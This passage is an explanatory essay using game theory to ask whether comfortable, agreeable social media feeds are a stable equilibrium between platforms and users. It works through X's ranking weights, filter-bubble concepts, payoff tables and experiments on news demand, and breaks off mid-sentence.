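# Why comfortable information spaces can be a stable equilibrium for platforms and users

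## Attention, ranking and the idea of a comfortable information space

A comfortable information space is a personal stream of content, such as a social media feed, podcast queue or set of newsletters, that mostly fits what its user already believes, likes and values, and seldom asks for effort or a change of mind. Critics have argued for decades that technology draws people into such spaces. A more specific claim is that platforms and users are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing course alone. On this account, platforms serve agreeable content because users reward it, and users stay because the content suits them. Judging this claim requires some understanding of how platforms make money and how their software ranks content.

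### Why attention is worth money

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained the scarcity of attention in a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. He used the example of his neighbours' pair of rabbits, which would breed and make lettuce scarce. Information similarly consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost therefore falls on the reader. Simon suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions.

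Simon drew from this the design rule that an information system helps an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out, so that people spend less time receiving it. A feed that picks a few dozen posts out of thousands does part of that job. But most large platforms charge users little or nothing and sell advertisers places in the feed, which gives them a reason to increase the time users spend on it. The market in which such services compete for people's limited time is known as the attention economy.

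Suppose a user scrolls past 200 posts in a visit, one in ten is an advertisement, and advertisers pay $10 for every thousand they place. The visit earns the platform 20 cents. If a better choice of posts keeps the user scrolling for another 50, the platform earns 5 cents more at almost no extra cost. Real prices also depend on who sees the advertisements and whether they click or buy, so revenue doesn't depend on time alone. Still, a platform funded by advertising has an incentive to filter posts well enough that people stay longer, whereas Simon wanted a filter that would save them time.

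### How a ranked feed works

The oldest kind of social media feed is chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows with the newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking. A model predicts how much the user will engage with each post, measured by activity such as clicks, viewing time, replies, shares and return visits, and the software orders posts by that prediction.

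Most platforms keep the details confidential (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). The exception is X, formerly Twitter, which has published large parts of its code since March 2023. When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the visible timeline in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from strangers whose posts resemble those the user has responded to. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

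A model then predicts what the user would do with each remaining post. X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions in its description of the system, including the probabilities that the user will like the post, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. The main input is the user's history of engagement.

Next, the software combines the predictions into one score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

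Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight X gives that action. Li and Gao stress that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the company's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X published its working weights in August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists the main ones.

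| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply or quote | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Antipov explains that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting, and that nobody's actual likes or reports enter the sum. Some readers of the code therefore concluded wrongly that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

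Ana, a hypothetical user, cycles to work and wants her city to close its centre to cars. Two posts could appear at the top of her feed. One is a photograph of a new cycle lane, which she has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to, so it scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. The other calls cyclists a menace. She has a 1% chance of liking it, a 6% chance of replying and a 1-in-2,000 chance of reporting it, so it scores 0.005 + 0.30 − 0.117 = 0.188 and ranks first. If there is also a 1-in-500 chance that she taps "not interested" on the hostile post, its score falls by 0.086 to about 0.10, and the photograph ranks first instead.

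The formula therefore favors comfort, because it heavily penalizes posts that people reject, but it also favors provocation, because it rewards replies. Which effect is stronger depends on the user and the weights. Li and Gao report that X's 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5. With that weight and everything else unchanged, the insult would top Ana's feed in both cases.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, describes how the software adjusts the order of posts after computing the sum. It lowers the score of each further post by the same author, cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter, and reshuffles the feed to separate posts that are too alike. About 35 posts reach the screen. The software then inserts advertisements, and may move ordinary posts so that the advertisements sit beside material it classes as safe for brands. These adjustments vary the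 authors and subjects in a feed, but they don't require a variety of opinions.

Finally, the software adds whatever Ana does with those posts to her history and bases its next predictions on it. This feedback loop is lopsided because she can react only to what the software has shown her, but she can steer it with some effort. Knight Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula as a good thing because a user who spends a little time marking unwanted posts gets a better feed. The same buttons remove both annoying junk and unwelcome arguments.

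This description of X's ranking system may be incomplete or out of date. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code where the running system depends on models, lists or settings that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release disclosed much more, but the weights keep changing. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes, meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

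### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

The worry predates this software. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "the Daily Me" for a newspaper tailored to one reader. Students at the lab had already built a working version called Fishwrap. Negroponte regarded the idea as a convenience, but Cass Sunstein, a law professor, saw it as a danger to democracy. Sunstein argued in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who filter out dissent end up in closed, like-minded groups, where discussion makes everyone's views more extreme. Sunstein called these groups echo chambers.

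In both accounts, readers choose what they see. In the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the writer and activist Eli Pariser described software making that choice instead. In Pariser's account, a filter bubble forms when a search engine or social network infers a person's tastes and quietly tailors what that person sees.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) argues that the debate had conflated two conditions. Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network of sources with inadequate coverage because relevant voices have dropped out of it. This can happen unintentionally, as when people rely for news on friends, who tend to think alike. Pariser's filter bubble is a variety in which software leaves out the relevant voices. An echo chamber, in Nguyen's usage, is a community whose members trust one another highly and have learned to distrust everyone outside.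 Much of what Sunstein called an echo chamber is a bubble in Nguyen's terms. Nguyen's usage is more helpful here because the two conditions respond differently to outside information. Hearing a missing argument can burst a bubble immediately, but it may make an echo chamber worse, since members who expect outsiders to lie will take the objection as proof that their leaders were right.

Bubbles also make people overconfident. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement is very weak evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached the view independently, because the believer chose them for agreeing. A feed that learns what Ana likes can select sources for her in the same way, without her noticing that she has a reason to discount their agreement.

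Some designers have recently tried to give the choice back to readers. In September 2026, DiResta and Kramer (2026) presented MySky in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. The tool lets anyone with an account on the social network Bluesky inspect their feed and change how it works. MySky is close to Negroponte's newspaper, except that the reader adjusts a ranking system instead of selecting sections.

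A comfortable information space is defined by the fit between a stream and its user. The definition doesn't specify who selected the content, whether anything important is missing, or whom the user trusts. Such a space can overlap with all of the concepts above, but it isn't the same as any of them.

Ana's feed can show the differences. Suppose first that she uses a chronological feed and follows only friends from her cycling club. The local shopkeepers, who fear for their trade, never appear in it, and she doesn't hear about them anywhere else, so she is in an epistemic bubble. It is not a filter bubble, because no software chose what she sees. It is not an echo chamber either, because when a colleague shows her a shopkeeper's accounts, she reads them with interest and begins to wonder about delivery hours.

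Now suppose that Ana sees the shopkeepers' posts every day, each one quoted by a campaigner who adds that the car lobby paid for it. She knows the opposing case well and believes none of it, so she is in an echo chamber but not a bubble. It is probably comfortable too, because every objection she sees comes with a reason to dismiss it.

In a third version, her feed still shows bicycle repairs, recipes and friends who agree with her, but she also reads the local paper and attends council meetings. The feed is as comfortable as before, yet her knowledge has no obvious gap. Whether she is in a bubble depends on all her sources, and the feed is only one of them. A comfortable feed therefore does not by itself show that someone is badly informed.

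### Agreeable, engaging, and good on reflection

What users like, what they engage with and what is good for them are different things, though discussions of feeds often treat them as the same. Content is agreeable if it fits the user's beliefs and tastes, and engaging if it produces activity that the platform can measure. It is good for the user, by their own judgement, if they would say a week later that they were glad to have seen it.

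A post can easily be engaging, pleasant or valuable without being all three. The post that called cyclists a menace engaged Ana but did not please her. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found this pattern on X, where the ranking treats outrage as interest and fills feeds with posts that provoke outrage. A friend's holiday picture may please her but get only a glance. A long explanation of the council's transport budget may be dull and get no reply, yet be the one post that month she was glad to have read.

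A ranking system like X's works most directly on the second property. It records what Ana does but has to infer why. When she replies to someone, the log doesn't show whether she is thanking them or telling them off. Pressing the "not interested" button is closer to a judgement, but she does it within seconds of seeing the post, and it may become clear only much later whether the post was worth her time.

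This matters for the claim about equilibrium, which speaks of agreeable content while platforms rank for engagement. The argument needs the two to coincide often enough that a platform in pursuit of engagement ends up serving comfort. It does not need comfort to be good for anyone. Players can settle into an equilibrium that all of them would, on reflection, prefer to leave. Set out in full, the claim has four premises:

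1. **Users choose agreeable content.** Offered material that fits their views and tastes alongside material that does not, people mostly pick the first and stay with it longer.
2. **Platforms earn more by serving it.** A feed of agreeable content brings in more revenue than the other feeds the platform could offer to the same users.
3. **Short-term incentives discourage change.** A user who turns to more demanding content pays in effort at once and benefits later, if at all, and a platform that changes its ranking alone risks losing viewing time to its rivals.
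4. **The pattern survives disturbance.** After a shock, such as an election, a redesign or a new competitor, users and platforms drift back to what they were doing before.

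## The game between a platform and its users

Together these premises describe a game in the technical sense, a situation in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) set out the definitions that economists still use. A game has players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Nash studied players who act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. This is a fair description of a platform and its millions of users, most of whom have never met one another.

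A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, taking the other players' choices as given. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Let U(f, r) be the payoff to users when the platform serves feed f and they respond with r, and let V(f, r) be the platform's payoff. The pair (f₀, r₀) is a Nash equilibrium if

U(f₀, r₀) ≥ U(f₀, r) for every response r, and

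V(f₀, r₀) ≥ V(f, r₀) for every feed f.

Each condition applies to a change in one player's choice while the other's stays fixed. Neither applies when both players change at once, so an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than an outcome that no player can reach alone.

People who work on platform safety already explain comfortable feeds in nearly these terms. Integrity Institute's *Filter Bubbles*, a guide for practitioners, attributes filter bubbles to the money platforms make from attention and a human bias towards information that feels comfortable, rather than to malicious platforms or ignorant users. On that account, each side does what suits it, given what the other does. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs, including those for choices that nobody is currently making.

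### A worked example

Suppose a platform can give all its users one of two feeds. An Agreeable feed shows each user posts that match what they already like and believe. A Mixed feed adds well-made posts by people who disagree. Users can Accept, which means scrolling through whatever arrives, or Seek, which means looking for other views and reading them carefully. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the users' payoff first in each cell and the platform's second.

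| | Users accept | Users seek other views |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeable feed** | 5, 6 | 4, 4 |
| **Mixed feed** | 3, 4 | 7, 7 |

Such numbers might arise from Ana's habits. When she accepts an Agreeable feed, she has a pleasant half-hour and the platform sells plenty of advertising. If she looks for the shopkeepers' side while the feed keeps showing her posts in favour of cycle lanes, she has to find everything herself, much of it on other sites. A Mixed feed irritates her if she only scrolls, so she leaves early. But if she is curious and the feed shows her the shopkeepers' best arguments, she learns something, stays longer and comes back.

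To find the equilibria, take each outcome in turn and let one side change while the other stays put.

| Starting point | Users change alone | Platform changes alone | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, Accept | 5 → 4 | 6 → 4 | Yes |
| Agreeable, Seek | 4 → 5 | 4 → 7 | No |
| Mixed, Accept | 3 → 7 | 4 → 6 | No |
| Mixed, Seek | 7 → 3 | 7 → 4 | Yes |

The comfortable outcome, an Agreeable feed with accepting users, is an equilibrium, and so is a Mixed feed with curious users. Both sides prefer the second, which raises one side's payoff from 5 to 7 and the other's from 6 to 7. But if they start in the comfortable outcome, they can stay there, because whichever side changes its strategy alone loses. Economists call this a coordination failure. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) describes poverty traps in the same way: each person takes the others'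 low investment as given and has no reason to invest alone, so the economy stays at the worse of two equilibria.

The comfortable equilibrium depends on only two comparisons. Users offered an Agreeable feed must prefer accepting it (5 against 4), and a platform with accepting users must earn more from agreeable content (6 against 4). These inequalities restate the first two premises of the claim, and either could be false. Hirota, applying game theory to social media, assumes that engagement is highest where disagreement persists, since people who agree have little reason to post rebuttals and corrections. If the Agreeable feed earned the platform 3 from accepting users instead of 6, the comfortable outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. The better outcome wouldn't necessarily follow, because the feed that earned more might be full of insults, like the post that called cyclists a menace,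 rather than Mixed in the sense used here.

### How many users would have to change

So far all users have moved together. Suppose instead that a share q of them accept and the rest seek, while the platform still has to choose one feed policy for everybody. Its average payoff per user is

Agreeable: 6q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 2q

Mixed: 4q + 7(1 − q) = 7 − 3q

The Agreeable feed gives the platform a higher payoff when 4 + 2q > 7 − 3q, or q > 0.6. The platform therefore stays with agreeable content as long as more than 60% of its users accept it.

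Users face a similar calculation if they don't know what they will get. Let p be the chance that the feed is Agreeable.

Accept: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

Seek: 4p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 3p

Accepting pays more when p is above 0.8, so users keep accepting while the chance of an agreeable feed exceeds 80%.

A company could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a trial of the Mixed feed. Suppose it tries the feed on a random one in ten visits. Users still have a 90% chance of an Agreeable feed, so they go on accepting, and the company records a payoff of 4 on the Mixed visits against 6 on the rest. These measurements are correct, but they don't show what a full switch would earn, because the trial gave users no reason to start seeking. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) demonstrates a related problem in a more general model. When users adapt their behaviour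 to an algorithm, the data a platform collects under that algorithm are a poor guide to what the same users would do under a different one.

The 60% threshold also explains why Ana can't change the platform's policy by herself. If the platform has a million users and all of them accept, her decision to seek lowers the share who accept to 99.9999%. The platform has no reason to react, and her payoff falls from 5 to 4. More than 400,000 people would have to switch before a Mixed feed became the better policy. Her choice is decisive only if exactly 400,000 others are already seeking, which she can't know. The platform's decision, by contrast, affects every user at once. It loses by switching only while users keep accepting, and once they see that the feed has changed permanently, their payoff is 7 from seeking and 3 from accepting.

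Real feeds are personal, and Ana's clicks alter what she sees. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much control this gives her. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. The algorithm selects for long stays. Tempting items hold everyone for longer, while other items hold people for less time but give certain users a greater reward. Those users can steer the algorithm only by refusing tempting items so often that showing them no longer produces longer stays on average. If a tempting item would hold Ana for ten minutes and a rewarding one, which she always opens, for four, she has to refuse tempting items more than 60% of the time to bring their average below four minutes.

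Each time Ana refuses an item, she misses whatever enjoyment it would have given her, and Shirali shows that only users who look far enough ahead find the effort worthwhile. The algorithm's initial estimate of her preferences is based on other users, so she has to do more to stand out if most of them want what is tempting. Personalisation therefore lets her control some of her own feed by giving up some enjoyment, but it gives her almost no control over the policy, such as the weights in the ranking formula or the objective behind them.

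### When the platform gains from restless users

In the original game, an Agreeable feed earned the platform only 4 when users sought other views, on the assumption that they did much of their seeking elsewhere. But Ana might do it on the platform, where she sees advertisements as she runs searches, opens long threads and argues in the replies, before going back to her pleasant feed. If so, the platform's payoff could be 8 instead of 4, with everything else in the game unchanged.

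| | Users accept | Users seek other views |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeable feed** | 5, 6 | 4, 8 |
| **Mixed feed** | 3, 4 | 7, 7 |

The platform now gets a higher payoff from the Agreeable feed whatever users do, with 6 rather than 4 if they accept and 8 rather than 7 if they seek. In game theory terms, Agreeable dominates Mixed, and Nash observed that no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy. Users know, or soon find out, that the feed will be Agreeable, and their best response is to accept it. This comfortable outcome is the only equilibrium, although both sides would still prefer the Mixed feed with users who seek.

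The two versions call for different remedies. In the original game, it is enough for the platform to switch to Mixed and more than 40% of its users to switch to seeking on the same day. Seeking would then be every user's best response and Mixed would be the platform's, so nobody would have a reason to switch back. A well-publicised announcement might bring this about, since no one loses by switching once the others have.

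The same joint move would not last in the altered game. While users were seeking, the platform could raise its payoff from 7 to 8 by returning to the Agreeable feed. That would leave users with 4, so they would go back to accepting for 5, and the platform would end up with the 6 it started from. Only a change in the payoffs can prevent this. One such change would be a charge on serving an Agreeable feed, whether a tax, a fine or a loss of advertisers. A charge between 1 and 2 would make the return unprofitable, but the comfortable outcome would remain an equilibrium, so the players would still need a joint move to leave it. With a charge above 2, the Mixed feed would be the platform's best choice whatever users do.

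An observer can't tell the two games apart while everyone stays comfortable, because the platform earns 6 and users get 5 in both. The games differ in what the platform would earn if many users grew restless while the feed stayed the same, which the observer may never have seen. Evidence that people accept agreeable feeds, and that platforms profit from this, therefore can't show which remedy would work.

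### What "stable" adds to "equilibrium"

An equilibrium is stable if behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance. The original game has a third equilibrium, which is not stable. If exactly 60% of users accept and the platform serves an Agreeable feed with a probability of 80%, both sides are indifferent between their options, so nobody gains by changing. Nash allowed for randomised strategies like this and proved that, with them, every finite game has at least one equilibrium. But if a few more users accept, the platform does better with agreeable content, and serving more of it makes accepting more attractive, so behaviour moves further from the equilibrium. John Harsanyi, who shared the Nobel prize with Nash, discussed the general problem at the seminar recorded in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. He said that a player who randomises in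 equilibrium has infinitely many other strategies that are just as good, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable.

Ties can also undermine an ordinary equilibrium. Suppose Ana got 5 from seeking other views under an Agreeable feed, the same as from accepting. The comfortable outcome would still meet Nash's definition, but users could drift into seeking without losing anything, and once enough of them did, the platform would switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses a small game with such ties to show that Nash equilibrium is too weak a test of whether a behavior will last. A strict equilibrium is safer because anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off. With the original payoffs, the comfortable outcome is strict, since a user who deviates alone loses 1 and a platform that does so loses 2.

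To see whether behaviour returns, one also needs a rule for how people adjust. A common choice is the replicator dynamics, which biologists devised for genes and social scientists now apply to habits. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average, and faster the bigger the advantage. One way to arrive at this rule is to suppose that people occasionally compare themselves with someone picked at random and copy that person if they are doing better. If p now stands for the share of visits on which the platform serves an Agreeable feed, the simplest version of the rule gives

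rate of change of q = q(1 − q)(5p − 4)

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(5q − 3)

The last bracket in each line is the payoff advantage worked out earlier. If play starts near the comfortable outcome, with q at 0.9 and p at 0.95, both brackets are positive and both shares climb back towards 1. If both shares start at 0.5, both brackets are negative and the players move towards the Mixed feed with curious users. If a scandal cuts the share of accepting users to 50% while 90% of visits still get an Agreeable feed, the brackets have opposite signs. Users then start returning to accepting while the platform starts moving away from agreeable content, and the outcome depends on who adjusts faster. If the platform responds slowly, the players may therefore return to the comfortable equilibrium even after a shock that takes users past their tipping point.

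Stability in this sense is local, meaning that behaviour starting near an equilibrium converges to it. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models misinformation policy as a game among three groups and derives inequalities under which this convergence occurs. Such a result doesn't cover large shocks or show which of several stable equilibria the players will initially reach.

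Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between equilibria, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as risk dominance. In a game with two players and two strategies each, the method takes what each player would lose if only that player left the equilibrium, multiplies the two losses, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The product is 1 × 2 = 2 for the comfortable equilibrium and 4 × 3 = 12 for the other, so the method selects the other. If each player thought the other equally likely to choose either strategy, both would abandon the comfortable equilibrium. With these payoffs, comfort lasts because the players begin there and expect it to continue.

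A stable equilibrium can be a bad outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that under the replicator dynamics, a population of traitors is stable, while a population of cooperators collapses as soon as a few traitors enter it. Computer scientists measure how far an equilibrium falls short by the "price of anarchy", which compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome the players could reach together. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) applies this measure to simulated networks in which agents form opinions and rewire their connections. In the original feed game, the combined payoffs are 11 in the comfortable equilibrium and 14 in the better one, if one is willing to add a user's satisfaction to a company's revenue.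 These totals cover only the players, so if comfortable feeds made the city's politics worse for people who never use the platform, the payoffs would not include that harm.

### If the platform commits first

Nash's definition treats the choices as simultaneous. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other sees it before responding. A platform that publishes its ranking policy and sticks to it would be a leader. With the original game's payoffs, users would respond to an Agreeable feed by accepting, which earns the platform 6, and to a Mixed feed by seeking, which earns it 7. The platform would therefore commit to the Mixed feed, and the comfortable outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

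The same holds in the altered game. Committing to the Agreeable feed still earns the platform 6, and committing to the Mixed feed still earns it 7. It can earn 8 only by letting users expect one feed and then serving another. So the commitment has to be binding, meaning that the company can't go back on it once users have changed their habits. A binding promise itself changes the game because it removes an option. Publishing the code is not enough, since X kept changing its system after releasing the weights.

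Cen and colleagues also let the platform move first, and assume that users know its algorithm perfectly. They suggest that platforms can benefit from being trustworthy, which they define as using an algorithm that gives users no reason to game it and guarantees them some minimum payoff. Users of such a platform click on what they want, which gives the platform reliable data. If so, a platform could want to commit to such an algorithm even without an outside threat.

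Commitment works well in the feed game because Ana's best response to a feed doesn't depend on what other users do. When platforms compete, a user's best choice often depends on what the others choose. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that commit to learning algorithms, after which each user picks one of the platforms. The quality of recommendations depends on the algorithm and on how much data the platform's users supply. If everyone is on the platform with the worse algorithm, a user who leaves alone joins a better algorithm that has almost no data to learn from, so nobody leaves. When the platforms keep their data separate, the quality users receive in equilibrium can lie anywhere between the best a platform could do for one lone user and the best it could do for all of them together. Sharing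 the data doesn't fully solve the problem, because good recommendations require some users to try things that may turn out badly, and each user would rather leave that to others.

Users can also lead, with the algorithm responding, as in Shirali's model. If all users in the original game could commit to seeking, the platform's best response would be a Mixed feed, and both sides would get 7. In the altered game, the platform would respond to seeking with an Agreeable feed, leaving users with 4, so they would do better to commit to accepting. Leading therefore helps users only when the platform has no incentive to exploit their curiosity, and it requires organisation that scattered users rarely have.

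### Can people who ignore the algorithm be players?

Ana opens the app on the train, scrolls and puts it away without calculating any payoffs, so it may seem odd to call this a strategy. The objection has force against one reading of Nash equilibrium, in which rational players work out what the others will do. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, a 1995 paper by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, shows how much that reading requires. Its two-player theorem assumes that each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. Few users know what a platform earns from them or how it ranks their feed.

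Nash anticipated the difficulty in his doctoral thesis, which gives a second interpretation of equilibrium that he called "mass action" and never published elsewhere. Kuhn and colleagues reproduce the passage, in which Nash writes that "it is unnecessary to assume that the participants have full knowledge" of the game or any inclination for complex reasoning. They only need to play repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies work better. If the frequencies of the strategies then settle down, they form an equilibrium. On this interpretation, Ana counts as a player because she repeats what has gone well for her. The platform's ranking model similarly adjusts towards whatever has produced engagement, and nobody at the company needs to have chosen comfort as the goal.

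At the same seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull made this precise. If people sometimes try out any strategy that would do better than average, every state in which behaviour stops changing is a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't follow if people only imitate one another, because a population in which everyone accepts the feed can stay that way simply because there is nobody else to copy. But even when people only imitate, a state that survives when a few people switch to other strategies must be a Nash equilibrium. To show that a comfortable pattern is an equilibrium, one would therefore want to see a few people try something different, find it worse and return, rather than just observe that the pattern has lasted.

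Evolutionary models apply this idea to platforms. *Evolutionary dynamics of a four-stakeholder ecosystem for misinformation governance on short-video platforms* represents internet users by the probability that they assess a story rationally and decline to spread it, and studies how this probability changes along with the behaviour of platforms, media and regulators. In Saig and Rosenfeld's (2025) *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, the mix of users can change even if no individual does, because people stay with a system if its predictions serve them well and leave if they don't, so the groups it serves best grow. With unlimited data and computing power, this process tends to leave only the fittest group, while under more realistic limits several groups can coexist. A platform could likewise fill up with accepting users because those who wanted something else had left.

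Many users are more attentive than the objection implies. Cen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which over half of the participants consciously adapted their behaviour to the algorithm, for example by not clicking on something that interested them because they didn't want to be shown more of it. Cen and colleagues call users naive if they ignore how their behaviour affects later recommendations. The comfortable equilibrium requires only that users choose the best response to each item as it arrives, which naive users still do.

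Adaptive readings also have limits, because adjustment doesn't always settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which people play only against their neighbours. For some payoffs, cooperators and defectors keep invading each other's territory without end. It also reports that a dominated strategy can survive indefinitely under some plausible learning rules, so even the altered feed game may not reach its Nash equilibrium.

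People also learn little from experience about outcomes that nobody has experienced. On any evening, Ana can compare accepting her Agreeable feed with seeking other views under it, and learn that accepting gives her 5 and seeking gives her 4. She can't try the outcome that would give her 7, because it requires the platform to change too, and even then the benefit may take weeks to arrive. Mass action can therefore explain why an inattentive population stays in the comfortable equilibrium, but its staying there is no evidence that people have compared the alternative and rejected it.

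## Do users choose agreeable content?

Testing the first premise therefore means watching people who have a real choice. They might prefer agreeable sources because they enjoy seeing their views confirmed, believe that sources which agree with them are more accurate, or have too little time to read both sides. Any of these motives can lead Ana to the same cycling newsletter, but what would make her stop reading it depends on the motive.

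### Pleasure and trust

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, and newspapers that can slant a story by leaving facts out. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Two papers can slant this story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" above a photograph of a queue for benefits, and the other runs "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes an optimistic strategist.

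In the model, d is the true figure, b is what the reader believes, s is the slant and n = d + s is the news as printed. A reader who buys the paper at price P gets

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of having any news at all, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ how much they dislike contradiction. The slant that suits the reader best is

s = (b − d) × φ/(χ + φ)

so the ideal story lies somewhere between the facts and the belief. Say that shop takings fell by 4% during a trial closure of Ana's city centre, and she had expected a 6% rise. If she dislikes slant and contradiction equally, she is happiest with a report that leaves the impression of a 1% rise. If she dislikes slant three times as much, she prefers the impression of a 1.5% fall. Only a reader with φ = 0 wants the plain figure.

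In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition doesn't stop newspapers from slanting news towards their readers' beliefs. When all readers share a belief, two rival papers slant as much as a monopolist would and compete only on price. When beliefs differ, the rivals move apart to reduce price competition, and each slants towards a position one and a half times as extreme as that of its most extreme reader. That last result depends on prices, and most feeds are free. A monopolist who owned two papers would match readers' tastes without overshooting them. A personalised feed resembles a monopolist with one edition per reader. Someone who reads two papers with opposite slants can recover all the facts, because each prints what the other leaves out, but a reader who dislikes contradiction has little reason to buy the second paper.

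Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro offered a different explanation in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want only accuracy but can't observe it directly, so they judge a source partly by whether its reports fit what they already think. Suppose Ana is 80% sure that closures help trade, and thinks a new website is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the site reports that closures help trade, Bayes' rule raises her estimate that it is good from 50% to 60%. If it reports the opposite, her estimate falls to 34%. Her reasoning is sound, yet she will tend to keep the sources that agree with her. A publisher who wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a motive to tell readers what they expect to hear.

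Reading habits alone can't separate the two explanations, since both predict that Ana reads people who agree with her. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) separated them with an experiment in late 2021 on about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They told participants that the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office had studied a $15 minimum wage and expected it to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and cost 1.4 million jobs. They then told half the participants that *The Boston Herald* had reported only the job losses, and the other half that it had reported both findings. Each statement was true of a different *Herald* article. All participants could then sign up for a weekly newsletter of the newspaper's articles. A second experiment used a Republican health plan and an article that left out the finding favourable to Republicans.

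Participants knew both findings, so they could see the omission and didn't have to judge the paper's accuracy by whether it agreed with them. The table shows how each slant affected sign-ups compared with balanced reporting.

| Voters | Slant | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right-wing | −8.6 | −11.9 to −5.3 |
| Trump | Left-wing | −5.2 | −10.0 to −0.4 |
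| Biden | Left-wing | −2.6 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| Trump | Right-wing | +0.5 | −3.6 to 4.5 |

With balanced reporting, between 18% and 19% of participants signed up. Hostile slant reduced sign-ups from that level by almost half among Biden voters and by over a quarter among Trump voters. Friendly slant neither attracted participants nor put them off, even though Biden voters rated the left-slanted newsletter about half a standard deviation less accurate than the balanced one. If people cared only about accuracy, friendly slant should have put them off, and if they cared only about having their views confirmed, it should have attracted them. Chopra and colleagues fitted a model of choice to these results and estimated that the two motives matter about equally.

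This evidence only partly supports the first premise. People do turn away from material slanted against them, but there is much less evidence that they seek out material slanted their way. A balanced newsletter did about as well as one slanted toward the reader's side. The intervals are wide enough that the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, and a newsletter from a paper that only 3% of participants had read in the past year is very different from a social media feed. Still, the experiment suggests that Ana would abandon a feed full of her opponents' propaganda sooner than one that presented both sides fairly.

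### Limited attention

People might also sort themselves into camps because their attention is limited, even if they neither enjoy agreement nor misjudge anyone's accuracy. Hu, Li and Tan (2021) derive this result in *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers*, using a game between readers that doesn't include a platform.

The state of the world is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the players don't know which. Here, +1 means that closing the centre to cars is good for the city, and −1 means that it is bad. Each player must eventually support or oppose the closure, and has a default, which is the decision they would make without further information. Ana's default is to support the closure, and the shopkeepers' is to oppose it. There is no penalty for a correct decision. The penalty for a wrong one is 1 if the player abandoned their default, and a smaller amount β, between 0 and 1, if they kept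 to it.

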